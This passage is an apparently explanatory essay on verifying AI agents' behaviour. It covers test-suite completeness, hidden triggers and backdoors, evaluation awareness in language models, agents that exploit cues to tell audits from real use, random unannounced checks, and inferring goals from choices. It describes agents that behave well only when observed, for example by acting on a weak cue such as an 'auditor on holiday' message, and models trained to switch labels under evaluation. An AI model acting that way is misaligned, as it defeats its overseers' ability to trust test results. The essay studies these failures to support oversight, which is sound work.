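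The search is long because the agent gives no sign of partial success. If the wording of its refusal changed after each correct digit, the tester could find the four-digit code one digit at a time, in at most ten attempts per digit, or 40 in total.

### Complete test suites

Testers often have a *specification*, a machine that behaves as the agent should. They want a *complete* test suite, a finite list of input sequences that any agent with different behaviour would fail. Moore's first result shows that no such suite exists for agents in general, but one does exist if the number of states is limited. If the specification has n states and the agent has at most m, the set of all sequences of n + m − 1 inputs is a complete suite.

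Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found a method that needs much less testing, now known as the W-method. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that an agent that passes the method's test suite and has no more states than the specification must give the same outputs as the specification on all of the infinitely many input sequences.

Suppose the company relaxes the cap so that the agent may place one order above £10,000 after each approval from a manager, and approvals do not accumulate. The specification has two states, "no approval" and "approval in hand", and two inputs, an approval and a request for a £12,000 machine. The agent acknowledges every approval. It declines a request if it has no approval, and otherwise places the order and uses up the approval.

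*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives the recipe for building the suite. Each test has three parts:

1. A sequence that takes the specification into one of its states. Here, doing nothing leaves it in "no approval", and one approval takes it to "approval in hand".
2. Any sequence of up to e + 1 inputs, where e is the number of states the agent may have beyond those of the specification.
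3. A sequence from a set that can tell any two states of the specification apart. Here a single request is enough, because the agent declines it in one state and places the order in the other.

With e = 0, and leaving out tests that are just the beginning of longer ones, this gives three tests: two requests; two approvals, then a request; and an approval, then two requests. An agent with at most two states that passes all three will handle every series of approvals and requests correctly.

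The suite can miss a fault in an agent with more states than the limit allows. Suppose a faulty agent can save up two approvals, which requires a third state. It declines both requests in the first test, correctly places one order after two approvals in the second, and places one order and declines the next request in the third. It passes all three tests, although it would wrongly place two orders if two requests followed two approvals. With e = 1, the suite grows to six tests, including that sequence, which the agent fails.

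In this example, each extra state doubles the number of tests, to 12 for e = 2 and about 3.1 million for e = 20. With p possible inputs instead of two, each extra state multiplies the work by about p. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) puts the worst-case length of a suite in proportion to

pᵉ⁺¹ n³.

For a specification with ten states, ten possible inputs and five extra states, that is about a billion. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as the measure of the tester's uncertainty about the agent, and describes the exponential factor as unavoidable. As in the combination lock, a few extra states can hide a code, so a complete suite has to include every possible code.

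A tester without a specification can try to build one from the agent's answers. Algorithms such as L* propose a machine that fits the answers so far, and testers usually check it by running a conformance suite on the agent. Any failure gives the algorithm new evidence. A pass guarantees that the machine is correct only if the agent has no more states than the suite allows for.

### Choosing a believable limit

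Vaandrager and Melse find the popularity of these suites somewhat surprising, because a tester who cannot see inside an agent usually has no sensible basis for assuming it has only a few extra states. Each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double the number of states.

Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption. They start with a set of familiar input sequences, typically those that reach each state of the specification, and assume that every state of the agent can be reached by one of these sequences followed by at most k further inputs. With ten possible inputs and k = 3, even a single familiar sequence allows for an agent with up to 1,111 states. They proved that several existing methods, including the W-method, produce complete suites under this assumption, so the same tests cover far more agents than their inventors had claimed.

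The assumption suits ordinary programming mistakes, which often show up a step or two away from normal use. For example, the agent that saves up approvals enters its faulty state after a second approval. But a 12-digit code puts the faulty behaviour many steps from anything familiar, so a tester who suspects a hidden trigger has little reason to assume that k is small.

For large neural networks, nobody has found a useful limit of either kind. A language model's next output depends on the text so far, so each text could put it in a different state. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reads up to 1,024 of them at once, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different full-length texts. Because this number is finite, a complete test suite exists for the model when it makes no random choices. But a limit this large is useless in a formula where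 the number of extra states is an exponent.

Many of those texts may amount to the same state, because the model would respond identically to everything that came after them. To use this, a tester would have to prove that enormous groups of texts are interchangeable, and no known method does so for large models. Counting the model's weights doesn't help much either, because even a model with few weights can distinguish a huge number of texts.

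Better test design cannot separate every pair of models that behave differently on some inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient query strategy can tell certain such pairs apart.

### Private coin tosses

Two agents can also differ internally and still respond to every input with the same probabilities. Suppose an early tosser tosses a coin on 1 January, remembers the result, and breaks the cap on 31 December if the coin landed heads. A late tosser keeps to the cap until 31 December, then tosses a coin and breaks the cap on heads. The early tosser has a settled plan from 1 January, while the late tosser has none until 31 December. Yet each has an even chance of breaking the cap on 31 December and no chance before then, so no series of yearly runs can tell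 them apart.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved a general result of this kind for strategies in games in 1953. Suppose an agent makes private coin tosses, remembers them and acts on them later. We can replace it with an agent that makes a fresh random choice at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the history of inputs and actions. The two agents produce every trace with the same probability, whatever inputs a tester chooses.

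To see how the replacement works, suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start of each month. After heads, it gives each order to A with probability 60%, and after tails with probability 40%. Its replacement has no coin, so it gives the first order to A with probability 50%. If that order goes to A, the original agent's coin probably landed heads, with a probability of 60%. The replacement therefore gives the second order to A with probability

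0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The chance that both orders go to A is then 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26. It is also 0.26 for the original agent, since 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.26. In general, the replacement chooses each action with the probability that the original would take it, given the history so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a trace gives the original agent's probability for the whole trace.

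Kuhn's theorem requires *perfect recall*, meaning that the replacement remembers everything it has observed and done. An agent that forgot its earlier orders would have to use the same probability each time. To match the first order, that probability would have to be 50%, so the chance of two orders to A would be 25% instead of 26%.

A policy consists only of action probabilities, so the early tosser and the late tosser have the same policy. That policy does not specify whether the agent has already decided to break the cap in December.

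If the agent is a program, a tester can still tell the early tosser from the late tosser by copying the agent partway through a run, without reading its memory. Suppose the tester saves the agent's memory on 1 June, makes 20 copies and runs each one to 31 December with fresh random numbers. Copies of the early tosser all do the same thing, because they share the remembered coin toss. Copies of the late tosser each make their own toss, so all 20 agree only about once in 500,000 attempts. Kuhn's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to runs that start from the beginning, each with its own coin tosses.

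### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that gives the same answers as a thinking person but differs from one in almost every other way. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than others.

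Only finitely many typed conversations fit into an hour, so a large team could in principle list all those in which one party always responds sensibly. The team might write that party's lines in the character of Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. A machine stores the list, and when a judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way.

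The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge could type. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply before the conversation began and the machine only looks them up. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but reasoned by quite different methods. He claims only that at least one kind of process, such as looking up stored conversations, does not count as intelligence. A machine whose makers equipped it to learn and solve problems could have intelligence of its own.

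The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so a conversation of 100 such sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

Others might defend that idea by adding that an intelligent system must avoid searching through an exponentially growing list. Block answers that this is a condition on the inner process, so anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion. He also doubts that the condition excludes every counterexample. A computer that calculated the motion of every particle in a person's body could imitate the person without such a list, and Block thinks it would not be intelligent either.

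A judge could also expose the machine by talking for longer than an hour, just as a longer test exposes an agent that misbehaves only after N inputs. Block points out that a larger table would cover a conversation of any given length, and that people cannot talk forever either.

### The dispute with Dennett

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, held that an agent has a belief or a desire if attributing it is part of a systematic and reliable way to predict what the agent does. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he discussed a chess program designer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and helped predict the rival program's play, but that program contained no such rule. Its early queen moves resulted from many other features of its design. If we could attribute a belief only after finding it written inside an agent, we would have to reject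 this one.

Dennett makes his best argument in *True Believers* (1981), where he imagines Martians who can predict every physical movement on Earth without thinking of people as having beliefs. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and correctly predict the movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted the same way. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, which we describe by saying what the broker wanted and believed. The pattern is in what people do, and many inner mechanisms could produce it.

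On this view, a difference in mechanism that could never affect behaviour does not change which beliefs an agent has. A defender of Dennett can add that Block's machine is irrelevant to real cases. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), Dennett argued that no real machine could pass a demanding conversation test by storing the answers, because there would be too many to store. If he is right, good behaviour in a wide range of tests is strong evidence against a lookup table, though not proof.

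Block's strongest point is that we already distinguish between producing good answers and passing on someone else's. In his example, Jones seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves and playing them against the other. Once we know this, we stop crediting Jones with the moves, however good they are. Block's machine also passes on other people's answers, though its programmers worked them out in advance.

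The chess example supports Block less than it seems to, because more testing would expose Jones. He would have no moves to copy if he faced one grandmaster alone. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, similarly argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it is not intelligent. But Block can stipulate a table that covers every question that could be asked in the time allowed. Anyone who still thinks this machine understands nothing must be basing that judgement on something other than its answers.

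Dennett and Block agree that different processes can produce the same behaviour, but they disagree about whether the difference matters to what an agent thinks. How the commission rule applies to the purchasing agent can depend on the answer. One agent might compare the commissions on offer and buy from whichever supplier pays more, while another looks up each purchase in a table that a dishonest manager wrote to collect the same commissions. If a tester removes supplier A's commission, both agents will switch to supplier B, so both break the rule if it forbids commissions from changing the choice of supplier. If the rule concerns motive, Dennett's view gives both agents the same motive because their choices follow the same pattern. On Block's view, the motive behind the table may belong only to the manager, and no test of the agent's choices can decide between the two views.

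## Agents that can tell when they are observed

A test shows how an agent behaves in ordinary use only if the agent would behave the same way without the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars that behaved differently when tested. Their software detected the official laboratory test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

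More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the software, because they would have reproduced the same signs of a test. In a study published in 2014, engineers at West Virginia University avoided those signs by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road too, so ordinary driving did not by itself explain the excess.

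The *regime* is the condition under which an agent acts, here observed or unobserved. A *regime cue* is anything the agent can perceive that correlates with the regime. One cue for Volkswagen's software was a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. For the purchasing agent, a cue might be an auditor's login or a supplier name that appears only in test orders.

### What Santos-Grueiro proved

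In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a paper also known as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, stated a theorem about agents of this kind. It has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on a regime cue.
3. Two of the possible policies agree on every history in the evaluator's set but differ on others.

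The two policies are therefore observationally equivalent, so no test confined to those histories can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro proves this by writing the probability of a test record as a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the agent's actions, all of which are the same for both policies.

The third assumption already guarantees two policies that agree whenever anyone tests them, so the theorem adds little to it. The proof also works without the cue, for example with two agents that ignore auditors and differ only on orders above £1 million, if nobody tests such orders. The number of tests doesn't have to be finite either. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative, not a universal impossibility result.

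A simulation in the same paper shows how large the hidden difference can be. Two agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. One always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. All the test grids have guardrails, but only half of the grids in later use do. In 100,000 test runs each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other agent 0.008%. In later use, the cautious agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other agent 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro designed the second agent to do this, so the simulation doesn't show how often such agents arise.

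### How probable such an agent is

Observers can still have reasons to think such an agent likely or unlikely, but those reasons must come from outside the tests. A purchasing agent with a £10,000 cap might be one of three kinds. An honest agent never breaks the cap. A careless agent breaks it in 1% of runs, whether or not it is observed. A watchful agent always recognises a test and breaks the cap only when unobserved.

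After 1,000 clean test runs, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the careless agent against the honest one by

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

A clean record doesn't change the odds between the watchful agent and the agent that always behaves well, because both were certain to produce one. Suppose the observer initially gave a probability of 90% to the well-behaved agent, 9% to the careless agent and 1% to the watchful agent. After the tests, the careless agent's probability falls to about 0.0004%, while the watchful agent's rises to 1.1%. The tests have removed most of the initial doubt about the agent, and almost all the remaining doubt is about what it does when unobserved.

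The result changes if the watchful agent sometimes mistakes a test for ordinary use. Suppose it does so in one test in ten, and breaks the cap in 1% of the runs it believes are ordinary use. It then breaks the cap in 0.1% of tests, so 1,000 clean tests multiply the odds that the agent is watchful by about 0.37, and 10,000 multiply them by about 0.00005. Clean tests can therefore lower the odds that an agent is watchful, but much more slowly than they lower the odds that it is careless.

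Volkswagen had a motive to write such software, and its engineers had access to the sensors. But an agent's behaviour can depend on a cue without anyone having a motive. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes strategic dependence from fragility, in which an agent merely relies on some feature of its tests. A robot that learned to steer by guardrails may fall into the lava without them. A clean test record is consistent with both kinds of dependence. An observer should look at the agent's incentives to estimate how probable strategic dependence is, and at the variety of its training and tests to estimate how probable fragility is.

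### How large the difference can be

An agent can behave differently in two regimes only as far as it can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro used this to derive a limit on the *gap*, the largest difference between regimes in the probability of any action or set of actions. If the agent breaks the cap in 2% of observed runs and 30% of unobserved ones, the gap is at least 28 percentage points.

Suppose the regimes are equally common, and let I be the mutual information between the regime and everything the agent perceives. Let P be the distribution of the agent's actions when observed, Q the distribution when unobserved, and M the average of the two. The information that the actions carry about the regime is

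½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where D, the relative entropy, measures how far one distribution is from another. Pinsker's inequality states that if two distributions differ by d in the probability of some event, D is at least 2d². Call the gap g. Since M lies halfway between P and Q, each of them differs from M by g/2, so each D is at least g²/2, and so is their average. By the data processing inequality, the actions cannot carry more information about the regime than the agent's perceptions do. Therefore g²/2 ≤ I, which gives

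g ≤ √(2I).

Information here is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The gap g also has an exact upper limit of 2q − 1, where q is the accuracy of the best guess about the regime from the agent's own perceptions. An observer could guess the regime from the agent's actions, for example by guessing "unobserved" whenever the agent breaks the cap. If the observer uses the most revealing action, the guess is right with probability ½ + g/2. This probability cannot exceed q, which gives the limit.

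The table compares the limits for a cue that gives the right answer equally often in both regimes.

| Correct guesses | I, in nats | Limit from √(2I) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 0.020 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 75% | 0.131 | 51 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 0.368 | 86 points | 80 points |
| 100% | 0.693 | 118 points | 100 points |

For weak cues the two limits almost coincide. For a perfect cue the information limit exceeds 100 points and so rules nothing out.

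A small gap between observed and unobserved behaviour can still be dangerous if the agent never mistakes a test for an unobserved run. An agent that breaks the cap whenever its 90% accurate cue indicates "unobserved" also breaks it in 10% of tests, so testers would soon catch it. Suppose instead that the agent sees a message that the auditor is on holiday in 20% of unobserved runs and in no observed ones. Its best guess about whether it is observed is right only 60% of the time, so the gap is at most 20 points. The agent can still break the cap every time it sees the message without ever breaking it in a test.

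Weak cues can also add up. If each of a month's 100 orders carries an independent cue that is right 60% of the time, an agent that follows the majority will correctly tell testing from use about 98% of the time. By the end of the month, the frequency of an action can then differ between tests and use by up to about 96 percentage points, instead of 20 with a single cue. Ordinary differences between tests and use also count as cues, so a company that tests its agent only on small orders gives it a cue.

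A second paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), extends the limit to harm. If the loss from an action lies between 0 and B, the average loss in the two regimes should differ by at most B√(2I). This holds if each action causes the same loss in both regimes, but the paper also allows the loss to depend on the regime, and then the limit fails. For example, deleting a test database causes no loss, while deleting the real one may cause a large loss, so an agent that deletes both has a large difference in average loss even if it has no cue.

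### Unannounced random checks

A company can remove the cue by waiting until the runs have ended and then choosing at random which ones to check. Nothing the agent perceives during a run can then depend on that choice, so *I* is zero and the agent must behave the same way, on average, in checked and unchecked runs.

Suppose a company runs many copies of its purchasing agent and checks a random 5% of 10,000 runs. If the agent breaks the cap in 1% of runs, the chance that the 500 checks catch no violation is

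0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

If all 500 checks are clean, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.6% on the violation rate. This limit also covers the 9,500 unchecked runs, because the random draw justifies assuming that they resemble the checked ones. If the company had announced in advance which 500 runs it would check, the agent could have broken the cap in all 9,500 others, and the overall violation rate could have been anything from 0 to 95%.

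The company must choose which runs to check secretly as well as randomly. If it chooses them in advance and the agent recognises 90% of them, only about 50 checks cover runs that the agent doesn't know are being checked, and the chance of finding no violations rises from 0.7% to about 60%. The log must also be complete, because a random sample of logged orders contains no information about orders the agent places by phone.

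Checks are still likely to miss very rare violations. If only one of the 10,000 runs contains a violation, the chance of checking that run is 5%. Checking after the event also cannot prevent the harm, so a company that fears a single disastrous order needs a control that can block the order.

An agent that knows about the checks may behave well because of them. Suppose a human buyer would gain £1,000 by breaking the cap and lose £30,000 if caught. With a 5% chance of a check, the expected penalty is £1,500, so a buyer who weighs only money will keep to the cap. The clean record accurately describes the buyer's conduct under random checks, but it does not show what the buyer would do if the company ended them.

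The auditor rule is a hyperproperty that concerns this kind of comparison between runs, so to test it, a company has to vary the cue. It could tell the agent in a random half of 2,000 runs that an auditor is reading the log, then secretly check all of them. Suppose the agent broke the cap in 30 runs, all without the notice. If the notice had no effect, the chance of that split would be about one in a billion. An even split would be less conclusive, because the agent may ignore the notice but respond to a cue the company did not vary.

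### AI models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a language model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In 2024, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3 Opus had remarked during a test that someone might have inserted a strange sentence to see whether it was paying attention. Systematic measurements followed in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes how Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests.

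The usual measure of how well a model recognises tests is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best result in Needham's study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, for example by using tools.

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on 12 models with 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. If a model with an AUROC of 0.89 made the best possible use of its scores in deciding how to act, the gap on these transcripts would be somewhere between 53 and 78 points.

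Some of this ability may come from differences between the transcripts that have little to do with testing. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so a model that called every chat a test would score about 0.60. Li and colleagues also attribute about 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts to the writing style of the model in the transcript. Every model they tested rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

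Style is also a cue that testers find hard to remove. One way to make a test realistic is to take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, but the influence of the original model's style did not steadily decline as they replaced more.

These experiments measure what a model can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what it would recognise unprompted, but they assume that the model answers honestly. The limit also depends on the questions. Choosing questions separately for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 over a fixed set, and better questions might raise it further.

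Other researchers look for unprompted remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes the rate as significantly higher than in earlier models.

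A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test. Yet a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. The prompts that the classifier scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark about testing.

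Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card, signs that the model was aware of a test appeared only in its internal activity in 6.5% of turns, only in its words in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Someone who read only the words would have missed about 96% of the turns with clear internal signs. The internal evidence was ambiguous in another 9.4% of turns. The absence of remarks about testing is therefore little reason to conclude that the model mistook the test for real use.

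### From recognising to acting

An agent that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, as an honest employee does when an auditor walks in. Recognition therefore shows only that the agent might behave differently in the test than outside it, and its behaviour in the test could be either better or worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a test if it infers that its actions are simulated and harm nobody, in which case the test exaggerates the risk.

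A model can learn to act on a cue. Santos-Grueiro trained a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to give one harmless label under evaluation and another in use. The model gave the right label for every new prompt when the standard announcements told it which setting it was in, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) when Santos-Grueiro reworded them.

Santos-Grueiro's detailed results do not support the conclusion that in about 84% of cases the model selected a different policy from the one it had shown under evaluation. Of the 2,421 failures, 1,920 contained neither label, so the rewording mainly disrupted the format of the answers. Of the 960 answers that contained a label, 959 had the evaluation label. A tester who tried reworded announcements would have seen the hidden label once. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, which was its stated aim, but it does not show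 how often ordinary training produces one.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model that nobody trained to behave differently when observed. Its researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, then repeated their behavioural tests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card, in which Anthropic reports modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic infers that the model may be somewhat more likely to take part in harmful misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest.

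Anthropic also suggests another explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Suppressing that activity would then make the model worse at spotting misuse in both, and the increase would not be evidence of a gap between them. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to suppress the same activity while the model handles copies of real requests. If it then cooperates with misuse more often than it did in real use, the activity was contributing to its caution there too.

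Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a formal assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable. If the model had recognised tests just as often but never mentioned it, the evaluator would not have had this reason to doubt the results.

Developers sometimes make test conditions differ from deployment on purpose. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Such a test helps show what the safeguards have to handle, but its violation rate does not estimate the rate in actual use, even if the model never recognises a test.

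### Training a model to ignore the cue

A developer can try to make an agent insensitive to the regime instead of hiding the regime from it. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro tests *regime-blind training*, which penalises a model whenever a small classifier can read the regime from the model's internal state. Santos-Grueiro gave Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 three faults each, all dependent on a cue: agreeing with a false claim if the user believed it, writing destructive code if the prompt mentioned a certain year, and revealing a secret in a debugging mode.

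In Qwen, the training stopped the false agreement only at a strength of about 1.0, the highest in the experiment, and the leak at about 0.83. It had no effect on the destructive code at any strength. In Llama, moderate training stopped all three faults, but each returned when the training became stronger, so a developer who found that the method worked could undo the result by applying more of it.

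The successful results still need confirmation. For the false agreement and the destructive code, the test prompts came from the training examples, so they don't show whether the fault would persist if the wording changed. Santos-Grueiro planned to confirm each result by retraining at a fixed strength within the range that had worked, but three of the strengths in the paper appear to lie outside that range. For Qwen's false agreement, for example, the paper gives a strength of 0.06, but the first experiment needed about 1.0.

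The experiments also show why a classifier's failure to detect the cue is weak evidence that the cue is gone. In Qwen, the classifier's accuracy fell to about chance at a strength of 0.5, but the model kept agreeing with the false claim until the strength reached about 1.0. The limit of √(2I) depends on all the information available to the agent, including any that this classifier could not detect.

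## Inferring goals and constraints from choices

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy, including how it acts with and without an auditor, may still not know what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, the purchasing agent's fourth rule forbids it to choose a supplier for the sake of a commission, but a policy gives only the probability of each action, not the reason for it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's goal from its choices. Kálmán raised an early version of this problem in 1964, when he asked whether someone who sees the best way of controlling a system can work out what the controller is minimising.

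The usual formulation represents a goal as a *reward function*, which gives a number for each action in each state of the environment. The agent wants the largest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total. The observer knows the policy and how actions change the state, and wants to find the rewards.

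### Why one policy fits many rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set is large, and it always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They called this a heuristic, because the agent's behaviour gives no evidence that its real goal has that property.

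Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding £5 to all of them, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, we add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Suppose the purchasing agent can sign a supply contract with A, and let Φ be 100 while the contract is in force and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the change adds 90 points when the agent signs and takes away 10 points in each later month. The discounted losses come to 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 90, which cancels the gain. If the agent ends the contract, it loses 100 points in that month instead of 10, and the total is again zero. An agent that enjoys signing contracts and dislikes being bound by them can therefore behave exactly like one that is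 indifferent to both.

### Which assumptions identify the reward

How much the observer can learn about an agent's goal depends on how the agent turns that goal into choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains unknown under several assumptions about how the agent chooses. If the agent is optimal, its policy is compatible with any reward that makes the same actions best. It buys from A every time whether A is better by £1 or by £1,000, so the observer can't tell how much better A is.

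An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If A is better than B by d pounds, taking future effects into account, the agent's odds of choosing A over B are

e^(βd) to 1,

where β measures how carefully it chooses. With β = 0.01, the agent chooses A 73% of the time if A is better by £100, and 99.3% of the time if A is better by £500. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows the strength of the preference, but only to an observer who knows β. If β is 0.02, choosing A 73% of the time indicates an advantage of only £50.

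Skalse and colleagues proved that, even when β is known, the policy of such an agent cannot reveal two kinds of change to its reward function. One is potential shaping. The other is any change that keeps the average reward for each action the same, such as paying £20 for each punctual delivery instead of £10 for every delivery, when half of all deliveries are late whatever the agent does.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a similar agent, which maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. They showed that an observer can assign any value v(s) to being in each state s, and that exactly one reward function will then fit both those values and the policy:

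R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, λ is the weight of the bonus, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that taking a in s leads to state s′, and the sum is over all s′. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n unknowns remain free.

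Each choice reflects both its immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. An observer can separate the two by watching agents that share a reward but discount the future differently. In the contract example, potential shaping made no difference at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the same rewards give 90 points for signing, but the later losses are worth only 10 × (0.5 + 0.5² + …) = 10. Signing is now 80 points more attractive, so the agent will sign more often.

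Cao and colleagues proved that two such agents are enough to identify the reward up to an added constant if their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way. If no reward fits both policies, at least one assumption was wrong, perhaps the assumption that the agents had the same goal. The method also requires knowing each agent's discount factor and λ, and if the agents' discount factors and environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that make no mistakes and rewards that depend only on the state. They needed several well-chosen environments to identify the reward up to an added constant and a positive multiple.

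Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the observer's purpose. Skalse and colleagues apply a version of the same-signal criterion, in which the data are sufficient if all rewards that fit them lead to the same answer to the observer's question. An observer who wants to find the best policy in the same environment can use any reward that fits the behaviour of an optimal agent, though such rewards may imply different best policies in a new environment. To check the commission rule, the observer needs to know only whether commissions affect the agent's reward.

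### When the agent may be irrational

These results all assume a known link between the agent's goal and its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a *planner*, a function that turns a reward into a policy, and consider the case where the planner is unknown too. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns the reward into the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. So without an assumption about the planner, the agent's choices cannot rule out any goal.

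Suppose the purchasing agent always buys from the cheaper supplier. It may want low prices and choose well, want high prices and always choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and follow a fixed instruction. Watching the agent in more environments cannot separate the first two explanations, because reversing both the goal and the planner always leaves the choices the same.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify an agent's true goal and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a goal and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A few lines of code added to the true pair are enough to compute the policy, and a few more produce a trivial pair from that policy, such as a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it. The trivial pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one. The reversed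 pair is about as simple as the true one, because it adds only two minus signs.

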